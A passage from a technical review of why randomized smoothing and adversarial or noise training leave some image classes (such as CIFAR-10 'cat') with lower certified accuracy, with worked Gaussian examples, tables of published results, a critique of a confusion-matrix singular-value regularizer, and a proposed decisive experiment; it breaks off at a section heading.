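Adversarial training with ε = 0.5 lets an attacker move each coordinate by up to 0.5. The most damaging attack pushes every point straight toward the boundary by 0.71, which is equivalent to moving the means to ±(1.5, 1.5). The best boundary is then at t = −0.25. Noise training at σ = 1 leaves the means in place and adds 1 to each variance, raising them to 3 and 2, and the best boundary is at t = −0.20.

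The table gives the result on clean inputs, in per cent. The last two columns give the values of the I_P curves at τ = 1, which are the shares of each class that are classified correctly and lie farther than 1 from the boundary. The bottom row is for the boundary that makes the two error rates equal.

| Boundary | t | Error, spread-out | Error, compact | Average error | Beyond 1, spread-out | Beyond 1, compact |
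|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | −0.40 | 1.12 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 94.2 | 92.4 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | −0.25 | 1.48 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 92.9 | 94.3 |
| Noise, σ = 1 | −0.20 | 1.62 | 0.43 | 1.02 | 92.4 | 94.8 |
| Equal errors | −0.49 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 94.9 | 91.0 |

Adversarial training raises the average error by only 0.05 points but widens the gap between the classes from 0.37 points to 0.98. The gap widens here because the same perturbation affects the compact class more, not because accuracy falls. Under attack, the clean-trained boundary mislabels 3.7% of the spread-out class and 4.3% of the compact one. Moving the boundary away from the compact class changes these rates to 4.7% and 3.1%, which lowers the average error. Noise has a similar effect, because adding 1 to the variance doubles it for the compact class but increases it by half for the spread-out class.

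Smoothing does not change a two-class linear classifier, so the vote over noisy copies does not contribute to these gaps. The last two columns are therefore the class-wise certified accuracies at radius 1, apart from sampling error. Accuracy and robustness can favor different classes. With the clean-trained boundary, the compact class has the lower error but fewer points beyond a distance of 1.

The example supports the data explanation only in part. If the two variances were equal, the best boundary would sit at the midpoint under all three kinds of training and there would be no gap. But unequal variances do not make a gap unavoidable, since the boundary in the bottom row removes it and raises average error by 0.02 points. Unequal variances let training sacrifice one class with little effect on average error, and the training objective determines how far it does so. Because noise training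 widens the gap, the example also supports the view that training on noise favours some classes.

Xu and colleagues prove that adversarial training raises the clean error of the spread-out class and lowers that of the compact one, for any number of dimensions and any ratio of variances, as long as ε is smaller than each coordinate of the mean. On CIFAR-10, however, it raised the error of every class. To match this, they add many coordinates whose means are smaller than ε. These coordinates help on clean data, but an attacker can reverse their effect. The clean error of both classes then rises, more so for the spread-out class.

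Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, criticise the analysis for depending on special choices of parameters. They also found errors in the proof of a theorem in a later paper by Ma and colleagues. Jin and colleagues cite that paper as showing that adversarial training with a larger radius increases the variance between classes.

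### Classes that resemble each other

A class can also be hard because other classes look like it. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) tests this by changing the list of classes while keeping the network design and training method fixed. It adds five or ten classes to a ten-class image data set, and the added classes either resemble the original ones or differ clearly from them. Predictions were generally more stable under perturbation when the classes were dissimilar. This is more direct evidence than an audit can give, because the experimenters changed the data.

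*DAFA* (2024) applies the same idea to adversarial training. It compares each CIFAR-10 class's accuracy under attack with the class's variance and its average distance from the other classes, and argues that a hard class gains more from moving its boundary with neighbouring classes than with distant ones. For example, "cat" would probably gain most from moving its boundary with "dog".

### Classes and groups with few examples

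Hu and colleagues prove that for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, robust training widens the gap in clean accuracy whenever one class is more common. A classifier that must withstand attacks relies less on the features, so class frequency influences its decisions more.

Their example has four strong features, 48 weak ones that an attacker can overturn, and a majority class about 7.4 times as common as the minority class. The best ordinary classifier mislabels less than 0.1% of each class. The best robust classifier mislabels half of the minority class and less than 0.1% of the majority. If the classes were equally common, the best robust classifier would mislabel about 2.3% of each.

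The same reasoning extends to noise training. Take two classes on a line with means at ±2 and variance 1, one of them ten times as common as the other. With training noise of standard deviation σ, the best boundary lies ln(10)·(1 + σ²)/4 from the midpoint, on the side of the rare class, so more noise moves it further in that direction. Increasing σ from 0 to 1 raises the rare class's error from 7.7% to 19.8% and lowers the common class's error from 0.5% to 0.1%.

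Results on real data match the theorem only partly. On handwritten digits, the extra gap from adversarial training grew as the classes became more unequal. On a CIFAR-10 cat-versus-dog task, this extra gap nearly vanished when one class was five or ten times as common as the other, because ordinary training already had near-zero accuracy on the rare class. Hu and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 images are more scattered than a Gaussian allows. They show that for heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are common, robust training can leave the gap unchanged or narrow it.

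*Orthogonal Uncertainty Representation of Data Manifold for Robust Long-Tailed Learning* (2023) reports a result closer to smoothing, for a network trained on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has 200 times as many images as the rarest. As noise moved the features further from their original values, accuracy fell earlier and faster on the rare classes than on the common ones.

Ordinary CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so unequal numbers cannot explain its gaps, but they could matter for groups of people. *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, a 2022 paper, used income data from five US states. The share of predictions it could certify was almost the same for Black and white people in states with balanced data, but differed widely in Oregon and Wisconsin, where the data include very few Black people. As in the decision-tree audit, the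 certificates concern errors in the training data, and other differences between the states could also explain the result.

Giving a small group more weight in training may not enlarge its certified radii. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* describes work by Tran and colleagues in which fairness measures reduced the average distance between training examples and the decision boundary, making the model easier to attack.

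## Evidence that separates the three explanations

All three explanations predict low accuracy on "cat", so that result cannot distinguish them. They predict different results when an experimenter removes the noise from one step, changes the amount of noise, or replaces noise training with another method. Published experiments cover some of these cases.

### Noise in training, in the vote, or in both

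Each cell of the table gives the lowest and highest class accuracy, in per cent, that Mohapatra and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. Where there is noise, σ is 0.25.

| | Unsmoothed | Smoothed by the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 78 to 96 | 0 to 72 |
| Trained on noisy images | not reported | 55 to 89 |

Smoothing a network trained without noise gives a gap of 72 points. Training with noise cuts the gap to 34 points, still wider than the ordinary network's 18 points. Filling the empty cell would show how much of that 16-point difference exists before the vote.

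Testing the noise-trained network on clean images would show how training moved its boundaries, and testing it on single noisy copies would show how hard each class is before the vote. The vote can leave a class's accuracy unchanged or reduce it to zero, depending on how the errors are spread across images. Suppose a two-class network labels 45% of one class's noisy copies correctly. If it is right on 45% of the copies of every image, the vote lowers the class's accuracy to 0%. If it is right on all copies of 45% of the images and on no copies of the rest, the accuracy stays at 45%.

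The single-copy proxy of Zargarbashi and colleagues comes close to this measurement, but it counts approvals whether or not the label is right. Filling the cell would take almost no extra computation. Certification already labels 100,000 noisy copies of every image, so an evaluator only has to save the count for the true label.

### Gaps that come with lower accuracy

Ordinary networks also have gaps between classes. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, a 2021 paper, reports that the largest gaps under ordinary training are 10.8 points on CIFAR-10, 30 on CIFAR-100 and 36 on STL-10, another ten-class set of photographs. Smoothing also lowers overall accuracy, which alone might widen the gap. Xu and colleagues raised the same question about adversarial training, and used their two-Gaussian example to argue that it can widen gaps even when average accuracy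 hardly changes.

A rough calculation can test whether lower accuracy alone would produce the gaps seen under smoothing. It takes the ten class error rates that Xu and colleagues measured for an ordinary network and multiplies every class's odds of an error (the error rate divided by the accuracy) by the same factor, chosen so that the average accuracy matches that of the smoothed classifiers at each noise level. The result is the gap to expect if smoothing made every class harder to the same degree. Figures are in per cent, and gaps are in percentage points.

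| σ | Average accuracy | Calculated class range | Measured class range | Calculated gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 82 | 69 to 94 | 68 to 93 | 25 | 26 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 58 to 91 | 55 to 89 | 33 | 34 |
| 0.50 | 64 | 44 to 84 | 42 to 82 | 41 | 40 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 27 to 72 | 21 to 73 | 45 | 52 |
| 1.50 | 35 | 18 to 61 | 10 to 61 | 43 | 51 |
| 3.00 | 18 | 8 to 37 | 1 to 41 | 29 | 40 |

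Up to σ = 0.50, the calculated gap is within about a point of the measured one, so a mechanism that singles out certain classes is not needed to explain the gaps of noise-trained classifiers at these noise levels. From σ = 1.00, the measured gap is 7 to 11 points wider than the calculated one, mainly because the worst class does worse than calculated. Shrinking or noise training could explain the difference.

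The calculation depends on the scaling rule, and the two sets of measurements come from different networks. Scaling the error rates instead of the odds would give a predicted gap of 41 points at σ = 0.25, wider than the measured one. Neither rule explains the clean-trained networks that collapse onto a single label under the vote.

### Which classes lose

Shrinking predicts that compact classes lose. Training on blurred data predicts that spread-out classes do, as in the two-Gaussian example of Xu and colleagues. A different pair of Gaussian classes shows both effects at once. Let both classes have the same centre in 100 dimensions, with a variance of 1 per coordinate for the compact class and 2 for the spread-out one. If training adds noise of level σ_t, the best classifier assigns a ball around the centre to the compact class, with radius R given by

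R²/d = (1 + σ_t²)(2 + σ_t²) ln((2 + σ_t²)/(1 + σ_t²))

Voting with noise σ_v adds about σ_v² per dimension to each noisy copy's squared distance from the centre, so the smoothed classifier's ball has a squared radius of about R² − dσ_v². The table gives the accuracy of the compact class, then of the spread-out class, in per cent.

| Training noise | No vote | Vote at σ = 0.5 | Vote at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
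| 0 | 99 / 99 | 84 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 / 90 | 100 / 99 | 0 / 100 |
| 1.0 | 100 / 7 | 100 / 25 | 100 / 98 |

The compact class does worse when the vote uses more noise than training did, and the spread-out class does worse when the vote uses less. With equal noise, both classes do well. Most published measurements of class gaps use equal noise or no training noise, so they cannot show this reversal. Cohen and colleagues varied only the training noise in one experiment, and repeating it with results broken down by class would test the prediction directly.

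On CIFAR-10 with equal noise levels, "cat" ranks last at both low and high σ, as it does in an ordinary network. This favours the data explanation, since a fixed order of difficulty can be explained without σ. It is only weak evidence against the other two explanations, because their effects nearly cancel in the Gaussian example when the noise levels match.

A direct test would compare each class's compactness with its certified accuracy, but the closest measurements don't do this. *CCAR* (2026) compares the mean cluster radii of the 100 classes in ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, to check that a training penalty makes classes tighter. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) measures how far each class lies from its nearest neighbours in other classes, then averages over the classes. Across altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, a larger distance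 generally went with higher accuracy under attack. In at least one exception, original MNIST had a smaller distance than a smoothed version but was slightly more robust. *DAFA* compares individual classes, but for adversarial training. None of these papers tests the shrinking argument, which concerns the shape of a class's region in pixel space and the votes it loses there.

### Replacing noise training with a denoiser

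Denoised smoothing still takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, but a denoiser cleans each copy before an ordinary classifier f labels it, so f doesn't need to be trained on noise. The certificate applies to the denoiser and f together.

Carlini and colleagues proposed using a diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model generates images by removing noise step by step, and it can learn to do this without class labels. As Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, explain, the developer picks the step whose noise level matches σ, rescales the noisy image to fit, and asks the model for a single estimate ε̂ of the noise. Subtracting that estimate leaves

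denoised image = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

Any error in the estimate stays in the image, multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and denoised versions grew steadily with σ.

This method helps test the noise-training explanation because f learns only from clean images, so its training never forces a compromise between overlapping noisy copies of different classes. If the gaps between classes stayed the same size, the cause would have to be the vote, the data or the denoiser. The denoiser could add its own bias, since a model that minimises squared error returns an average of the clean images that could have produced its input, which might make a noisy cat look more like a dog.

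The table compares three classifiers on CIFAR-10 by accuracy at r = 0, in per cent. The last row comes from Cohen and colleagues.

| Base classifier | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, classifier trained on clean images | 78.4 | 62.0 | 38.6 |
| Denoiser, classifier fine-tuned on denoised images | 79.0 | 72.8 | 61.6 |
| Noise training, no denoiser | 77 | 66 | 47 |

At σ = 0.25, the clean-trained classifier behind a denoiser is about as accurate as the noise-trained one, so comparing their per-class accuracies would isolate the effect of noise training from differences in average accuracy. At σ = 1.00, the clean-trained classifier is 8 points less accurate, which would confound the comparison. Fine-tuning recovers 23 points there, but it again trains the classifier on labelled images that noise has altered.

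Hedayatnia and colleagues go further and fine-tune on the noise that misleads the classifier most after denoising. At σ = 1.00, this raises the average certified radius from 1.578 to 1.774 but lowers accuracy at r = 0 from 61.6% to 60.0%. They certify 500 test images and report overall figures. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) also reports certified robustness as a share of the whole test set. We can't tell from these figures whether "cat" still ranks last.

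### Harm from other augmentations

Other changes to training images can also harm particular classes, even with no vote involved. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun trained ImageNet networks on random crops. They varied the smallest permitted crop from the whole image down to 8% of it and averaged over 20 networks at each setting. Allowing smaller crops raised overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. Introducing crops also lowered accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%.

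Weight decay and dropout also lowered accuracy on some classes. Weight decay penalises large weights and dropout switches off random units during training, so neither alters the images. Overlap between distorted images therefore cannot be the only reason training lowers accuracy on some classes.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested for each class whether cropping had raised accuracy. For ResNet-50, a standard network, they rejected that hypothesis for 4.5% of classes at 95% confidence, about as many as chance could produce. At 99% confidence they rejected it for 2.6%, more than chance would explain. The same test gave 0.7% for a small vision transformer and 0.0% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, so the harm depends on the model as well as the augmentation.

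Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, trace much of the harm from cropping to overlap between classes. A tight crop of a car can look like a typical picture of a wheel, so the network learns to label wheels as cars. This closely resembles the argument about noise training, in which noisy copies of one class land among those of another.

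Part of the measured harm from cropping came from the labels. Many ImageNet photographs fit several classes, and a second set of annotations lists every plausible label. The 50 classes that cropping hurt most lost 5 points on the original labels but only 1 point on the second set. "Barn spider" scored highest with the strongest cropping when any plausible label counted as correct. CIFAR-10's classes overlap much less in meaning, but a blurred image can still be ambiguous to a person, so some of the confusion between "cat" and "dog" at high noise may be unavoidable.

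Balestriero and colleagues had tried turning off cropping for the 50 harmed classes, but in a rerun this lowered those classes' average accuracy from 53.9% to 43.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the overlap explanation by instead weakening cropping for the 50 classes whose false positives had increased most. The harmed classes' average accuracy rose to 56.3%, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. A similar test for smoothing would be to train with less noise on "dog" and check whether "cat" recovers.

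Later papers extend the finding to other augmentations. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines methods that combine two training images into one. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures how much augmentation widens the range of class accuracies on five data sets and proposes a way to limit this effect. These studies make it plausible that noise training creates gaps by itself, but finding out how large those gaps are requires measuring the empty cell.

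### A decisive experiment

The experiment would train CIFAR-10 networks at four noise levels (0, 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00) and test each one without smoothing and with smoothing at σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00, for 16 combinations. Mohapatra and colleagues found that worst-class accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 4.8 points between runs, so each training level needs several networks. Five would reduce the standard error of their mean to about 2 points.

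Every combination should use all 1,000 test images per class, since 50 would leave too much sampling error. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, certifying 12 smoothed combinations with five networks each would take about 2,500 hours using 100,000 noisy copies per image. Using 1,000 copies would cut this to about 25 hours. It would also lower the largest certifiable radius from 3.8σ to about 2.5σ, which is enough to compare classes. Saving the counts for all ten labels would also give the accuracy on single noisy copies and a confusion matrix for every combination.

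The experiment also needs unsmoothed networks with the same average accuracy as each smoothed classifier. Developers can weaken a clean-trained network by stopping training early or using fewer training images. Both methods are worth testing because each may reduce accuracy more for some classes than others.

If the vote causes the gaps, they should widen as the vote noise rises with training held fixed, and be much smaller on single noisy copies. Compact classes should be the first to lose votes, to a few classes with large decision regions. If noise training causes the gaps, they should already appear in unsmoothed networks, and changing the training noise with the vote held fixed should change which class does worst. If the data and the model cause the gaps, the classes should keep roughly the same order throughout, and the weakened unsmoothed networks should have gaps as wide as the smoothed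 ones. The causes may also combine, and the grid would show where each effect is largest.

To test the role of geometry, the experimenter should measure each class's spread and its distance from the other classes before training. With only ten classes, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, about 0.2 would be enough, but it has only 100 test images per class, so each class accuracy would have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

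## Training a smoothed classifier for its worst class

Noise training minimises the average loss over all images, so a decrease in loss on "ship" images can offset an equal increase on "cat" images. A developer can try to narrow the gap between classes with principal eigenvalue regularization, a method from Jin and colleagues. It trains a noise-trained network for ten more passes through the data, with a second goal that puts extra weight on the kinds of mistake that dominate the network's confusion matrix.

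### A class's error as a column sum

The confusion matrix has one column for each true class and one row for each predicted label. Entry (i, j) is the share of class j's inputs that the smoothed classifier labels i. Jin and colleagues set the diagonal, where the correct answers would go, to zero. Each column then adds up to the error rate of its class, and the largest column sum is the worst-class error. An invented example with three classes:

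| | True cat | True dog | True ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled cat | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Labelled dog | 0.40 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Labelled ship | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Error of the class | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Jin and colleagues minimise the largest singular value of the matrix rather than the largest column sum itself. The largest singular value is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector, and in the example it is 0.42.

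The matrix's largest singular value limits the worst-class error. Multiplying the matrix by a vector that is 1 for class j and 0 elsewhere returns column j, so the largest singular value is at least the length of any column. With K classes, a column that adds up to an error rate e has at most K − 1 non-zero entries, so its length is at least e/√(K − 1). The worst-class error is therefore at most √(K − 1) times the largest singular value.

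### The bound and its terms

The theory concerns new images, while the developer can only measure mistakes on the training set. It uses PAC-Bayesian analysis, which limits how far performance on new data can fall short of performance on the training data by considering what happens to a network when its weights change slightly at random. For the smoothed classifier the result has the form

worst-class error ≤ μ·s + T

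Here s is the largest singular value of the training-set confusion matrix, where an image counts as a mistake unless the correct label leads by more than a margin γ. The factor μ converts the singular value into a column sum and is at most √K. T accounts for the difference between training images and new ones, and depends on the network's weights and the training set.

To see how large μ is in practice, Jin and colleagues generated 10,000 random confusion matrices with 10 to 100 classes, and μ was always close to 1. But all classes have roughly the same error in a random matrix, and the method is meant for classes with unequal errors. Suppose one of ten classes has an error of 60%, the other nine have 20%, and each class's mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels. Then the singular value s is 0.27, much closer to the average error of 24% than to the worst class's 60%, so μ has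 to be 2.2.

Jin and colleagues call s the largest eigenvalue, but it is the largest singular value. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. If a classifier with two classes labels half of class 1 as class 2 and never makes the opposite mistake, both eigenvalues of the matrix of its errors are 0, while the largest singular value is 0.5. Using the eigenvalue in the formula would make the first term 0 even though the worst class has an error of 50%, and no value of μ could correct this. The mistake does not affect the algorithm, which computes singular vectors. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the singular value throughout their derivation of a similar bound for adversarial training in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*.

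That paper also writes out T. Apart from an unspecified constant factor, it is

μ·√( K·(Φ + ln(n·m/δ)) / ((m − 8K)·γ²) )

where m is the number of training images in the smallest class, n the number of layers, and δ the chance that the bound fails. Φ grows with the length of the largest image, the depth and width of the network and the size of its weights. The values are enormous. Take a small network with five layers of 64 units, weight matrices that never lengthen a vector, images of length up to 28, and CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images per class. At γ = 0.1 the square root is about 2,700, and an error rate can't exceed 1. A margin 100 times as large would still leave 27.

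The formula also requires more than 8K training images in every class, where K is the number of classes. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so each would need more than 1,600 training images, but each has only 500. This kind of bound gives a reason to try penalising s, but it guarantees nothing about a network of realistic size.

A more important limit for smoothing is that the derivation assumes noise barely moves the network's output. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) states a condition of this kind exactly. For any input, in at least half of all random draws, noise on the input and weights together must change every output by less than γ/8, which is about 0.01 when γ = 0.1. But the base classifier's answers vary from one noisy copy to the next. Cats get smaller radii than ships because of that variation,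 and the condition largely rules it out.

The bound also covers only whether the predicted label is correct. An image whose correct label wins 51% of the noisy copies counts the same as one where it wins 99%, although the first has a radius of almost zero. Jin, Yi and Huang prove a bound that holds under any perturbation within a certified radius, but only for overall error with two classes. Neither theorem limits worst-class certified accuracy at a positive radius, which the experiments measure.

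### How the fine-tuning works

Training needs to know how a change in the weights would change s. Counts have no useful gradient, so Jin and colleagues split the problem in two: they compute exactly how s depends on each cell of the matrix, and use a smooth stand-in for how each cell depends on the weights. The procedure starts from a finished network and repeats these steps in each epoch (one pass through the training set):

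1. Estimate the smoothed classifier's confusion matrix on the training set, using 100 draws of noise.
2. Find the pair of unit vectors u and v that belong to the largest singular value. The derivative of s with respect to cell (i, j) is G_ij = u_i·v_j.
3. Go through the training images in small batches, adding fresh noise to each and computing the usual loss.
4. For an image that falls in cell (i, j) of the matrix, add G_ij times a penalty for the distance between the network's output and the true label, after adding γ = 0.1 to the output for every wrong class.

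In the three-class example the weights come out as follows.

| Mistake | Share of the class | Weight G |
|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled dog | 40% | 0.961 |
| Cat labelled ship | 10% | 0.242 |
| Ship labelled dog | 5% | 0.117 |
| Dog labelled ship | 5% | 0.012 |
| Ship labelled cat | 5% | 0.005 |
| Dog labelled cat | 20% | 0.002 |

Almost all the extra effort goes to cats that the classifier labels "dog". A fifth of all dogs are labeled "cat", but that mistake gets almost no weight, because a weight is large only when the true class is weak and the wrong label is one the classifier predicts often. Pushing cats out of the "dog" region will probably cause more dogs to be labeled "cat". The next epoch's matrix would reflect that change and shift the weights, so the method needs to re-estimate the matrix every epoch.

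The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. As Jin and colleagues write it, the divergence is infinite whenever the network gives a wrong class any probability. A working program presumably swaps the two arguments, and the penalty would then be ordinary cross-entropy. In that case, apart from the small margin, the method amounts to multiplying the loss of each misclassified image by 1 + G_ij, a number between 1 and 2.

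In the ten-class example with one weak class, the extra weight would be 0.24 for the weak class's mistakes and between 0.04 and 0.08 for the rest. This is a mild intervention, consistent with the small changes in overall accuracy that Jin and colleagues report.

Computing the matrix takes the most time. If each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gets 100 noisy copies, each epoch needs five million extra predictions, or about 12 minutes at the speed that Cohen and colleagues reported. Ten epochs would add roughly two hours.

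### Results on CIFAR-10

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the noise-trained networks of Cohen and colleagues for ten epochs with their own method, and for the same ten epochs with four methods borrowed from adversarial training:

- FRL (Fair Robust Learning), by Xu and colleagues, gives weak classes more weight in the loss and trains them against larger perturbations.
- CFA, as *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes it, adjusts the size of the attack and the strength of regularization for each class according to that class's accuracy under attack on validation images.
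- WAT concentrates on the worst class, setting the weights with Hedge, an algorithm that keeps shifting weight toward whichever option is losing most.
- FAAL, from *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024), also reweights classes by their performance under attack, and in the version used here it perturbs the network's weights during training as well.

The table gives worst-class certified accuracy in per cent for each method. The last two columns give overall certified accuracy before fine-tuning and after principal eigenvalue regularization (PER).

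| σ | Radius | Before | FRL | CFA | WAT | FAAL | PER | Overall before | Overall, PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 38 | 40 | 42 | 40 | 44 | 46 | 71.4 | 71.8 |
| 0.12 | 0.25 | 26 | 26 | 28 | 28 | 30 | 30 | 58.6 | 59.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 42 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 44 | 48 | 68.0 | 69.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 32 | 34 | 32 | 34 | 36 | 42 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 20 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 22 | 24 | 42.8 | 43.8 |
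| 0.50 | 0.12 | 36 | 38 | 40 | 40 | 38 | 42 | 59.4 | 59.8 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 26 | 30 | 30 | 32 | 32 | 34 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 20 | 41.4 | 41.2 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 23.4 | 23.6 |

PER raises the worst class's certified accuracy in every row, by 6.0 points on average. WAT raises it by 3.3 points on average, FAAL by 3.1, CFA by 2.4 and FRL by 1.3. Those four lower overall certified accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points on average, while PER raises it by 0.4.

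At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.25, the gap between the average and the worst class falls from 28 points to 18. The images, the noise level and the vote are the same before and after, so if this gain is real, the training objective accounts for part of the gap. Most of the gap remains, and at σ = 0.50 and radius 1.0 the worst class has almost no certificates under any method.

On the SmoothAdv networks, PER raises worst-class accuracy by 2 to 12 points and changes overall accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The largest rise is from 26% to 38%, at σ = 0.50 and radius 0.12. FAAL, the only other method that Jin and colleagues tried on these networks, raises worst-class accuracy by 0 to 4 points and lowers overall accuracy by up to 1.8 points. With PER at σ = 0.50, SmoothAdv's worst-class accuracy is no higher than that of plain noise training, although its overall accuracy at radius 1.0 is 31.0%, compared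 with 23.6% for plain noise training.

### How large the gains really are

Each class has 50 test images, so the rise from 32% to 42% is five more certified images (16 to 21), the rise from 14% to 20% is three more (7 to 10), and the rise from 2% to 4% is one more (1 to 2).

Every method was tested on the same images, which makes the comparison more precise. How much more depends on how many images each method did better on, which the table doesn't report. If PER did better on five images and worse on none, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If it did better on eight and worse on three, the figure is 23%. The worst class may also change, in which case the two scores come from different images.

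The consistency of the results is better evidence than any single row. The rows are not independent, since an image with a radius above 0.50 also counts at 0.25. But the worst class improved in all six separate networks, three with plain noise training and three with SmoothAdv. If fine-tuning had no effect and each network were equally likely to go up or down, all six would improve one time in 64. Jin and colleagues also chart the standard deviation of the ten class accuracies at radius 0.12, which depends on all 500 images. PER has the lowest standard deviation at each noise level.

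These results support the claim that ten epochs of PER help the worst class. They don't show that the penalty caused all of the improvement, because the table has no row for ten more epochs of ordinary noise training. The baseline networks had no fine-tuning, and the four rival methods also improved on them in most rows.

The claim that PER beats those rivals is weaker still. On the noise-trained networks, PER ties with the best of them in three of nine rows, leads by one image in five, and leads by three images in one. The three-image lead, at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.25, is the most impressive result in the table.

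The competing methods may also have been at a disadvantage. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* describes CFA as a method for training a network from scratch, and ordinary noise training involves no attack whose size CFA could adjust. *Enhancing Robust Fairness* used 80 epochs of fine-tuning for FRL. The table compares, in percentage points, the mean gain in worst-class certified accuracy under smoothing with the gain in worst-class accuracy under attack in that paper, where attacks could change every pixel value by up to 8/255.

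| Method | Gain under smoothing | Gain under adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FRL | 1.3 | 12.2 |
| CFA | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| WAT | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| FAAL | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Singular-value penalty | 6.0 | 14.2 |

The right-hand column uses 1,000 test images per class, so gains of this size are far outside sampling error. FRL's figure comes from fine-tuning a larger network, and the other four come from training a smaller one for 200 epochs. The penalty again ranks first, but FAAL is only 1.3 points behind. Because the worst class can gain 10 points or more from long training, ten epochs at a low learning rate probably understate what all five methods could do for a smoothed classifier.

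*DAFA* notes that class accuracies vary more than average accuracy, so its experiments use three random seeds and average results over the last five epochs of each run, or 15 models per figure. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, report their smoothing results as single figures with no spread. Certifying all 1,000 test images from each of the three weakest CIFAR-10 classes would take about 12.5 hours per network at the speed of Cohen and colleagues. Doing this at one noise level, with a control network that gets ordinary fine-tuning, would settle most of the doubt about their results.

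### Tiny-ImageNet

The second test used Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of 64×64-pixel images. Jin and colleagues took a network trained on 50 million images from a diffusion model, fine-tuned it for five epochs on the standard training set, and certified it with 10,000 noisy copies per image. For each radius, they report the best certified accuracy over three noise levels: 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25.

| Radius | Overall before | Overall after | Chosen class before | Chosen class after |
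|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.8 | 65.0 | 26 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 48.6 | 49.2 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.15 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 2 | 4 |

The gains in the chosen class are three images, three images and one. They may also be inflated by a bias that the CIFAR-10 results avoid. The chosen class was the original network's worst, and the lowest score among 200 classes usually reflects some bad luck as well as difficulty. The class would therefore tend to improve after almost any retraining, even if the penalty had no effect. Fine-tuning a control network without the penalty would show how much of the gain to expect from retraining alone. Reporting the best of three noise levels is a smaller problem, since a deployed classifier has to use one.

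### Whether the training set points to the right class

PER takes its weights from mistakes on the training set, but the classes that do worst there may not do worst on new images. In *Enhancing Robust Fairness*, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network could have different worst classes on the training and test images. Fine-tuning with FRL or FAAL made the class rankings on the two sets agree even less. The singular-value penalty kept the rankings closer, although its designers don't claim that it fixes the mismatch, which may lie in the data. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) criticizes methods that reweight training samples on similar grounds, and adjusts the training labels of each class instead.

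Worst-class accuracy can be far higher on training images than on test images. *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies a later form of the penalty, without smoothing, to data in which a few classes have most of the images. On a version of CIFAR-100 of this kind, the worst class reaches 14% accuracy on test images, compared with 8% for the best earlier methods. Its accuracy on the training images is above 92%, so a confusion matrix measured on those images contains few errors to penalise.

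*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* found that noise training narrows the difference between training and test accuracy, so this problem should be less severe for smoothed classifiers. Nobody seems to have compared the two class rankings for a smoothed classifier. The comparison would need only the counts that PER already collects and a certified test set.

Zhu and colleagues make two changes to the method that could carry over to smoothing. They replace the counts with a smooth formula, so the gradient of the singular value flows directly to the weights. They also update the matrix after every batch of 128 images by averaging the batch's estimate with the running one, which avoids a full pass over the training set. The averaging matters because each batch holds about one image per class. Without averaging, overall accuracy fell from 51.9% to 50.2% on the CIFAR-100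 data and from 57.5% to 55.8% on a similar version of ImageNet.

### Other ways to train for particular classes

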